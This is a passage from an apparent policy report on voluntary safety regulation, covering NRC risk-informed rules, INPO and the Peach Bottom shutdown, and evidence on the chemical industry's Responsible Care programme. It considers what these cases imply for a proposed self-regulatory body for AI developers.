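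Commissioner Merrifield proposed a middle position. He agreed that an owner should not reduce quality assurance on low-risk equipment without increasing it on high-risk equipment. But he saw no safety reason to require an owner that wanted the risk-informed version of one rule to adopt the risk-informed versions of all the others.

The Commission settled on something close to this in January 2001, when it considered a rule about combustible gases, such as the hydrogen that a damaged reactor can produce. It decided that an owner could not adopt only parts of a risk-informed alternative. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2001), Chairman Meserve warned that owners might otherwise take the changes that reduced their burden and ignore those that improved safety. Each plant could also end up with its own rules, which would make it hard for NRC staff to tell whether the plant complied. However,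 owners could still choose which alternatives to adopt, so they could take every one that saved money overall and decline the rest.

The Commission also agreed that voluntary rules did not need a backfit analysis. Diaz worried that, because owners must obey a voluntary rule once they adopt it, the NRC could gradually build a second rulebook without showing that its new requirements were worthwhile. The Commission responded by requiring some cost-benefit justification for each one. McGaffigan gave the practical reason that owners would never use a voluntary rule if it contained burdens that were not worth their cost. An optional regime can therefore usually add only as many safety duties as owners will accept in return for the relief that comes with them.

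### Fire protection

Fire has been a particular concern at nuclear plants since a serious fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. The NRC wrote its deterministic fire rules before anyone had developed PRAs for fires. In 2001 the National Fire Protection Association published NFPA 805, a risk-informed standard for nuclear plants. The NRC accepted it in 2004 as a voluntary alternative to the deterministic rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Harris is first to use new fire protection standards*.

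The NRC received letters of intent to switch for 51 reactors, about half of the 104 in the country at the time (Claims Journal, 2010). The owners of three later withdrew.

Many owners had a strong reason to apply besides the merits of the standard. The NRC acknowledged in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection* that it had offered enforcement discretion (choosing not to penalise certain violations) to owners that struggled to meet the old rules, as well as to those that simply preferred the new ones. ProPublica's *US Nuclear Plants Drafting Customized Fire Plans* reported that plants with longstanding fire-safety problems had enrolled, and that the NRC would enforce only the most serious violations at each plant until it approved that plant's new plan.

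This gave the NRC effective leverage, and it attracted the plants that most needed to improve. But the reward came too early, because the grace period ran from a date in the owner's letter of intent, before the owner had finished the work. According to the NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011), the agency lengthened the period from two years to three and then granted more time so that owners could learn from the pilot plants.

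The pilots were slow. The owner of Shearon Harris, a plant in North Carolina, volunteered in 2005, applied in May 2008 and was still sending the NRC additional material in April 2010. By 2011 the NRC had too few reviewers for the applications it expected, so it decided to assign more staff, spread out the applications and seek a longer grace period to match. ProPublica expected the process to last until at least 2016. A plant could therefore spend years without fully meeting the old rules or completing the analysis that would replace them.

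The switch produced some safety improvements. At Shearon Harris, the analysis led the owner to install another fire detection system and another diesel generator. The owner also cut labour by replacing human fire patrols with automated detection. But Shearon Harris was one of the first volunteers, and owners that joined mainly to escape enforcement may have gained less from the analysis.

Owners were disappointed with the cost. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) puts the cost of a fire PRA at more than about $6 million and says most adopters could not see a clear business benefit. The industry also believed the prescribed methods greatly overestimated the risk of fire. Companies have an interest in saying a safety analysis is too expensive and too pessimistic, so these complaints may be exaggerated. But if owners saw so little benefit, the relief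 from enforcement probably explains much of the enrolment.

### Equipment classification and the wider question

The first part of Travers's plan became the rule 10 CFR 50.69. An owner that adopts it sorts equipment by importance to safety and can treat the less important items less strictly. Travers had expected full implementation to take four to eight years. The count of applications in the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* begins in 2014, fifteen years after the Commission voted for voluntary adoption.

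Uptake has been high since then. The country has a little over 90 operating reactors, and by the end of September 2025 owners had applied to use the rule at 73 reactors. The NRC had approved 67 of these applications and was reviewing the other six. A second option lets an owner keep a reactor running for up to 30 days with certain equipment out of service, if an up-to-date risk calculation supports it. Owners had applied for this option at 71 reactors, and the NRC had approved 65.

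Kee and Johnson would not have expected these figures. They argued in 2016 that owners had little incentive to pay for PRA work the law did not require. They estimated that maintaining a PRA cost about $1 million a year at a two-reactor site. An option to test equipment less often saved such a site at most $250,000 a year, far below the range Travers had suggested for his plan as a whole. Among the plant shutdowns reported since 2006, they found only two that the 30-day option could have prevented. Perhaps owners adopted more options later because they had already paid for their PRAs, which made each additional use cheaper.

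So Travers was broadly right that owners would switch without compulsion, although it took much longer than he had planned. But he had predicted that they would switch if the new rules were an improvement, and the two popular options are improvements for owners because they mainly offer flexibility. Their popularity is weak evidence that owners would volunteer for rules that mostly added safety duties. The new rules were also supposed to improve safety by directing owners' attention to important equipment that the old rules neglected, but the application figures don't show how much attention that equipment has received.

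Uptake also depended on the NRC's attitude. Kee and Johnson thought the agency was more comfortable using PRA to set testing and repair times, which it had previously based on engineering judgement, than to approve a plant's design. For years the industry tried to use PRA to resolve a concern about debris interfering with reactor cooling after an accident. The conventional solution would have required expensive alterations and exposed workers to radiation. The risk-informed analysis cost up to about $7 million, and by 2016 no plant had resolved the concern with it.

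In February 2011 the NRC set up a task force to consider a more comprehensive risk-informed approach and asked it, among other things, to revisit whether the use of risk information should remain voluntary. In 2012 the task force proposed a common risk-management framework for everything the NRC regulates. The Commission did not adopt it as a new framework, and owners of existing plants still apply for the main risk-informed options one at a time.

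### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The voluntary options depend on compulsory rules and inspections, and the US government has recently begun to relax both. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the deployment of reactors, and in it told the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which the NRC quotes as requiring a "wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance documents". The order required the agency to work with other parts of the government on the revision, including the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and to replace its flexible timetables for licensing decisions with fixed deadlines. It also required the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in the Reactor Oversight Process.

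In March 2026 the Commission approved an overhaul of its baseline inspections. The changes would cut annual direct inspection hours at plants by 38%, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis put the reduction in security inspection at about 50%. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked for similar changes the previous summer in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), which called for "right-sizing requirements" and faster approvals.

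The NRC did offer evidence for the cuts. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), staff reviewed the inspection findings, unplanned shutdowns and events that could have led to accidents recorded since the oversight process began. The agency eliminated five procedures under which inspectors had found few problems and moved the parts most relevant to risk into other procedures. A risk-informed regulator should move inspectors away from areas where they rarely find problems. However, inspectors may find few problems in an area partly because plant owners know they will look there.

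The NRC is also offering more alternatives to its traditional rules. Part 53 is a new risk-informed framework for licensing future plants of any reactor type, and applicants can choose whether to use it. Congress had asked for an optional framework in a 2019 law. The backfit rule can't explain why Part 53 is optional, because that rule protects existing plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further package of 17 measures, which Power Magazine reported includes risk-informed alternatives to longstanding prescriptive requirements, along with changes to emergency preparedness and quality assurance.

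Critics say the reforms weaken the regulator, and Davis-Besse strongly supports their argument. The NRC had inspected that plant less after judging its owner a good performer, and it missed the hole in the reactor lid. A good safety record is again the main justification for inspecting less, this time across the whole industry. The NRC can point to its latest annual assessments, which found every operating plant safe, but those assessments depend partly on the inspections it is now cutting.

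The NRC is also losing staff. It hired 117 people and lost 290 in fiscal year 2025, then hired 72 and lost 357 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026. The figures for the two years may not be strictly comparable because the NRC planned to start counting temporary staff in 2026. The losses matter more under an optional regime because each owner can submit its own analysis, and NRC staff must be able to find the mistakes in it. In 2011 the NRC struggled to find enough reviewers for the fire-protection applications alone.

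## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects the plants separately from the NRC and evaluates how well each company operates its reactors. No law requires a company to join, yet every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor has always been a member. INPO concentrates on management, which the NRC has never succeeded in including in its risk estimates. Some writers now want a similar body for AI developers.

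### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, whose fees provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Roughly a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO compares the plant with "standards of excellence" that the industry helps to write and that often exceed those rules.

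An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. In the larger reviews, 18 to 25 experts watch the staff at work, put operating crews through simulated emergencies and examine how managers lead. The company's chief executive then attends a meeting to hear the results. In 1983, INPO began giving chief executives an overall assessment of each plant, which became a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 5 as performance at which the margin to nuclear safety is "substantially reduced".

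The public never sees these ratings, but chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, and those with struggling plants have to explain to the other executives what went wrong and how they will fix it. The chairman of American Electric Power said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units.

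INPO also manages the accreditation of training programmes, but a separate board decides which programmes to accredit. In 2007, utilities could hold at most two of the board's five seats. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC recognises that the board's standards meet the NRC's compulsory training rule, so this part of the voluntary system helps companies satisfy a legal duty.

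If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never done so.

### Why every company joined

Three Mile Island showed the utilities that an accident at one plant could damage them all. A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose its investment because of a careless company in another state. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, explains the industry's transformation by this shared exposure. It describes "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to common standards because they depend on one another.

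Insurance also gave members a financial reason to meet INPO's standards. Many buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a collective insurer, and have told INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports, which affect their premiums. INPO expected that a suspended member would have difficulty getting insurance, and NRC rules require reactor owners to insure against damage at their sites.

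President Carter's commission on the accident also influenced the decision to found INPO, and the companies knew that the NRC would be watching whether they improved. Membership was therefore voluntary in roughly the same sense as in the invented example of five firms, once the penalty for staying out was high enough to make firm E join. By contrast, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without outside inspection of its members.

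### Peach Bottom

Universal membership does not guarantee that members will act on what INPO tells them. The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the company's two most senior executives that they were worried about supervision, standards and the plant's culture. A year later they rated the plant 5. Management was so defensive that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter, and a small team returned in April 1986 to check on progress. After another evaluation that autumn, INPO raised the rating to 4.

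Government pressure was no more successful at first. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and in November the agency's chairman met privately with the chief executive.

According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut the plant down. People the company later interviewed described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

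The NRC's information came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told management first, but this had no result. INPO had recognised the management problem more than two years earlier, but it apparently did not discover the sleeping. It had improved the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It assembled a panel of industry advisers at the company's request. But the company still blamed the operators, and it sent the NRC a recovery plan without letting the panel review it properly. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because headquarters had not fundamentally changed. In September the NRC's commissioners also refused to accept that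 the plant alone was at fault. INPO rated the plant 5 again that month.

In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have lost a job over it, although plant staff had. INPO asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

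The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. Nearly all of the penalty therefore came from losing permission to operate.

INPO understood the company's problems better than the company did, and Pate's letter probably hastened the change of leadership. But INPO's private warnings had failed for more than two years while the plant was running. Insurance doesn't seem to have helped either. The company had authorised INPO to send its evaluations to NEIL in November 1984, before the first of these warnings, and Pate's detailed chronology lists no action by the insurer. The company replaced its leaders only after the NRC had kept the plant shut for months.

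### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's performance has improved since INPO began. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

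It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every company joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also imposed new requirements after Three Mile Island, and companies learned from experience and PRAs. Deregulation then exposed some plants to competitive electricity markets, where an idle reactor loses money. Output is also a poor measure of safety, since a company can raise it by postponing a necessary shutdown, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

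People in the industry divide the credit for safer plants. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and risk-informed regulation. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, gives the utilities' teams "the bulk of the credit". *Uranium Triangle* (2022) points to outside pressure instead, suggesting that plants became safer after the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had received since 1954.

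INPO's narrower campaigns provide slightly better evidence. The number of damaging failures in plants' main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began special visits in 2004, and by 2007 it reported that the trend had stabilised. But INPO starts such campaigns when results are unusually bad, and some of those results would probably have improved anyway.

Rees's interviews are stronger evidence about how INPO gained its influence than about how many accidents it prevented. INPO probably helped prevent accidents, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from that of other factors.

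### Secrecy, independence and the NRC

INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so people living near a plant rated 5 would not learn of it from INPO. Outside researchers also cannot check whether poor ratings predict later trouble, which would be very useful to know before anyone copied the system.

INPO replies that plant workers would stop speaking frankly if their words could reach the newspapers or a court. This is plausible, and INPO has some safeguards. If it learns of a violation that a company must report to the NRC, it makes sure the NRC hears about it. NRC staff can also observe evaluations if the company agrees, though a company with something to hide is the least likely to agree.

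A related worry is that INPO answers to the companies it judges. Utility executives dominate its board, and their companies fund it. INPO has an advisory council of outsiders and refuses to campaign for nuclear power because that could damage its credibility, but Peach Bottom is better evidence of its independence. In that case, Pate told a member's board that its senior managers were the problem. Members also have their own reason to want a strict INPO, because each is exposed to the others' mistakes.

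Devanney thinks INPO has become too strict. He calls it bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and objects that it does not weigh the cost of its demands against their benefits. INPO's members can restrain its spending because they approve its fees through the board, but a body whose main job is to prevent a ruinous accident will tend to undervalue everything else.

The other danger is that the public regulator relaxes because a private one exists. The watchdog group POGO made a similar complaint in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), which quotes an NRC official's 1987 remark that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". INPO says it does not replace the NRC, and at Peach Bottom it plainly could not have done so. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body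 would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation. The NRC's recent cuts to inspections make this concern more pressing for nuclear power.

### Copying the model for AI

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), one of two essays from April 2026 that apply these ideas to AI, cites INPO as an example of safety culture that came before regulation. Arbel wants governments to reward safer AI developers with tax credits, preference in public purchasing and prestigious awards, partly because he sees little political appetite for mandates in the United States. INPO is an awkward precedent for this. Its standards went beyond the NRC's rules, but the companies founded it after a major accident, and they already needed the NRC's permission to operate.

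In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) prefers a model from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US securities brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers must belong to FINRA to trade, and it can fine, suspend or permanently ban them.

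Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would require the leading AI developers to join a similar body and would create an agency to supervise it. The starting point would be the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that, he writes, includes every major developer except xAI. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further safety tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the body failed to act.

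Mark Thomas proposes a mandate that the industry would help to run. He insists on compulsory membership because he thinks developers will otherwise keep cutting safety work to stay ahead of rivals. When he shared his essay online, he acknowledged that many details of how to adapt and govern such a body were still unspecified.

Some of the conditions that helped INPO also exist in AI. Thomas expects an AI equivalent to have perhaps a dozen members, fewer than INPO has, so executives could easily keep track of one another. But each developer would have a seat on the board and a great deal of political influence. Thomas would therefore add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers.

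AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But unlike most utilities in 1979, they compete for the same customers, so a smaller failure at one developer might help its rivals. Competition also discourages developers from sharing lessons, because an honest account of a safety problem can reveal how a model works.

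AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL either, and insurers would find the role difficult. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer only $500 million of cover per policy, with a further tier from the government, and that cyber insurers have struggled with data that are secret and soon out of date. Judging by Peach Bottom, the lack of a common insurer may not matter much. Legislators could also create shared exposure through a proposal Thomas describes, in which members of private governing bodies certified by the government would receive protection from lawsuits. If one member had a safety failure, the body could lose its certification and every other member could lose its protection. He points out that peer pressure would be weak in a body with very few members.

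Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is a more practical obstacle. INPO's members mostly exchange information about equipment and working methods, and keep power-market data private. An AI body might need its members to agree to delay new products, which looks much more like an agreement not to compete. FINRA can coordinate rival firms because Congress authorized it to by law, and an AI body would probably need similar legislation.

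The largest gap is the lack of a regulator that can step in when voluntary oversight fails. No US agency licenses frontier AI developers, so none can stop one from operating as the NRC stopped Philadelphia Electric. The supervising agency Thomas proposes would fill this gap, but Congress would have to create it. Without such an agency, a purely voluntary AI inspectorate would have roughly the tools INPO used at Peach Bottom between 1984 and 1987, except for the insurer.

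## Chemical companies and the evidence on who joins voluntary programmes

Unlike the nuclear companies, most US chemical companies stayed out of their industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports of toxic emissions from all but the smaller chemical plants, whether or not their owners are members. Researchers have used these reports to study which companies join and whether they do better after joining.

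### A programme without inspectors

Canadian chemical producers launched Responsible Care in 1985. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. US companies adopted it in October 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or think inherently unsafe.

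The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Companies could avoid it by leaving the association or never joining. Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as process safety, emergency response and pollution prevention. This was management-based regulation by a private body, because each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

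Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the report, but no outsider had to check any of this. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

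### The dirtier companies joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990. The emissions reports cover substances ranging from food colouring to phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, so they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

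Members' plants were dirtier than predicted, and members tended to be in the dirtier branches of the industry. They were also larger and better known than other companies, and depended more on chemicals for their business. King and Lenox suggest two motives for joining. A company as prominent as DuPont loses so much from the industry's bad name that it may benefit from improving the industry's reputation even if others do nothing. A dirty company gains protection, because after an accident or in a lawsuit it can claim to have followed accepted practice. The most harmful firm joined for this second reason in one version of the invented five-firm example.

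King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. They found no sign that the membership was getting worse over time, because companies that joined after 1990 resembled existing members.

*What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* cites research on programmes in industrialised countries that, by contrast, mainly attracted plants that were already fairly clean and could get credit for equipment they had bought earlier. An official therefore can't correct for self-selection by assuming that volunteers are either better or worse than average.

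### Did members improve faster?

King and Lenox found that members improved slightly more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996, compared with what was normal for their size and branch of the industry. The difference was about 6% of a standard deviation per year. Non-members also increased their annual rate of reduction in total emissions by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members increased theirs by less than 2. These comparisons matter because a programme that attracts dirty companies could still be a good one if it cleaned them up.

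One possible explanation is that membership relieved companies of outside pressure and they relaxed their efforts. Another, which King and Lenox also raise, is that the programme directed public attention towards the companies that had not joined. If so, the programme improved non-members too, and comparing members with them understates its benefits.

Members may also have had lasting disadvantages, such as older plants, that the data did not capture. King and Lenox tried to control for these with a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each company with its own record. This works if the hidden differences don't change over the period. However, the estimate depends on companies that joined or left the programme during those years, and there were few of them. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about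 claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

### Correcting for self-selection

Ideally, researchers would assign membership by lottery. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not do this, so in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* they looked for what economists call an instrument, something that pushed companies into the programme but had no other connection with how much a particular plant polluted.

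Suppose Dow Chemical owns a plant in New Jersey, where local officials are pressing it to cut pollution. Dow will have to clean up that plant anyway, so joining the programme costs it little extra. But pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up its plant in Louisiana. If companies facing such pressure at one plant join more often, and their other plants then become cleaner, the programme probably caused the improvement.

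Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this idea to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, measuring toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee before the correction and 3% to 5% more after it, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from the kind of company that joined. The 95% confidence interval for their main estimate of membership's effect ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

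The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, found a worse result for the programme. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The increase was therefore equal to roughly four years of average cuts. The difference between the two versions gives reason to doubt the exact figure, but neither found that members had become cleaner.

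The method assumes that pressure on a company in one state affects its pollution in other states only through the programme, and nobody can fully test this. If Dow developed a cleaner process for New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, pressure in New Jersey would reduce pollution in Louisiana without any help from the programme. That would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain the disappointing result. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look worse than it was.

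For companies with a single plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to use other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Prior membership is a less convincing instrument because heavy polluters had more reason to join a lobby and may also have had more trouble cutting their pollution later.

### Accidents

The programme looks better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. It counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, in 23,780 plant-years.

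One of their two corrections was matching, in which researchers compare each member's plant with non-members' plants that had a similar probability of joining, based on features such as size. Matching assumes that the researchers have measured every difference that matters. If members' managers were already more worried about safety before joining, for example, the researchers could mistake the effects of that worry for effects of the programme.

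The other correction used an instrumental variable, the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to control these pollutants, so a company with a high share had less to lose by promising to cut pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that such controls have little effect on accidents. For example, burning off fumes before they leave a chimney does not prevent falls or tank explosions.

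| Method | Difference in accidents per 100 plants per year |
|---|---|
| Members against all non-members, uncorrected | 0.47 more |
| Matching | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrument | 2.99 fewer |

In the uncorrected comparison, the programme appears to increase accidents, but both corrected estimates suggest that it prevented them. The instrumental-variable estimate is a 69% reduction, which is hard to believe because it implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants per year without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. That estimate was also only marginally significant, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The matching estimate is a reduction of about 30%, which is more plausible but relies on the stronger assumption that no hidden differences remained.

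If both sets of results are right, companies in the programme prevented some accidents but did not reduce their pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a sensible explanation for the difference. Accidents raise insurance and legal costs, workers want to avoid them, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention. The programme made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers, which may have increased that attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and companies gained little from emitting less of several of the chemicals because the law did not regulate them. The programme seems to have worked where members already had reasons to act.

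Members also got the shared protection they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. Outsiders may have given members credit they had not earned, or they may have correctly judged that members had become safer.

### Outside auditors arrive

The association added a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for legal violations or measure emissions. In 2002 it announced a stricter system. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Members were losing interest in a programme that required little more than the law did.

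From 2005, independent auditors had to certify every member's management system, and all members had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. The auditors visit headquarters and plants, and members must renew their certificates every three years. Members also have to show progress, but the standard still sets no emissions limit.

This change allows a before-and-after comparison, which can badly mislead on its own. A 20% fall in members' emissions after the audits began would look like success, unless non-members' emissions also fell by 20%. A similar problem arose with the EPA's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme for cutting toxic releases that ended in 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, describe a dispute in which one team credited the programme with significant reductions and another argued that the effect vanished once researchers allowed for changes over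 time.

Vidovic and colleagues therefore subtracted the change in emissions at non-members' plants from the change at members' plants, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend if the audits had never started. In preliminary results for 1995 to 2010, emissions fell in both groups, though members' plants remained dirtier throughout. Certification had no statistically significant effect on how fast members' emissions fell.

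The result was the same for accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members across 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

These results don't rule out a benefit from audits, because serious accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a moderate improvement. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any early preparation would have made the later change look smaller. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification. In both, certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But an audit can confirm that a company has a planning process without showing that its plans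 are ambitious, and the chemical results should discourage anyone who expects audits to make a voluntary programme work.

### What sanctions change

King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, preferably from "informed outsiders" who can inspect a company and have no stake in the outcome. They contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which had the NRC's backing. *Policing pollution*, a Criminology Research Council study of Responsible Care, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody enforces the code against the minority that would otherwise free-ride.

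Sanctions should also affect who joins. A dirty company gains from a programme that never expels anyone, because it gets the reputation of membership without doing what the programme requires. If expulsion is likely and public, joining could leave the company with a worse reputation than staying out would. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on a 2003 study by Lenox and Nash that compared four trade-association programmes, some with a credible threat of expulsion and some without. The comparison supports the idea that sanctions change who joins, but four programmes are too few to settle the matter, since they also differ in their members and in the public pressure on them.

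Companies that stay out of a voluntary programme for fear of expulsion can go on polluting as before, so the programme can have cleaner members without making the industry cleaner. A strict programme can give customers and insurers a reliable signal about its members, but only the government can make the companies outside it improve.

### The industry's reply, and the limits of emissions data

When Lenox publicised the findings again in 2002, the industry replied that its critics were describing an old programme. It said it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added compulsory security measures with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry's spokesman, Yosie, also pointed out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development had formally recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative that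 year. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Nick Basta argued that compulsory compliance and audits had put the chemical industry ahead of others, even if the programme had begun as a defensive move.

The reforms were real and answered the complaint that nobody checked members' work. King later took a fairly hopeful view. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise". The later studies of certification don't yet justify that much optimism.

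The industry could make a stronger defence by questioning how pollution is measured. Companies report their own emissions. They do not have to publish their output, so researchers usually divide pollution by the number of employees. A plant that replaces workers with machines then looks dirtier even if it emits no more per tonne of product. King and Lenox filled gaps in their data with a figure for each plant's change in output. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider this figure unreliable because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report it as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their own results did not depend on it, and they found no reduction with other measures of pollution either, so these problems probably don't explain the main finding.

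Safety management also covers more than emissions. A plant can release very little in normal operation and still have a badly maintained tank that could kill people nearby. Judging Responsible Care by emissions alone would miss the likely reduction in accidents. Even the rate of ordinary accidents may be a poor measure of the risk of the worst ones. Elliott (2007) thought researchers still needed to test whether a plant's record of everyday injuries was related to major chemical accidents.

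King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few are measured as closely as chemicals. AI developers have no comparable record of standardised reports on the harm each company causes, going back to before they made their voluntary commitments. If careless developers joined a voluntary programme for cover, outsiders would have much more trouble finding out.

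## Offshore oil: safety management before and after it became compulsory

Britain and the United States each made safety management compulsory for offshore oil companies after a disaster, Britain in 1992 and the United States in 2010. US regulators had proposed a similar programme in 1991 but decided to let companies adopt it voluntarily. Britain requires each installation to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough. The installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case, whereas a US operator must have a safety management system but can start work before the regulator has accepted it.

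### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 a gas explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. The company's system for passing information between shifts had failed, so a rule about valves would not have prevented the accident.

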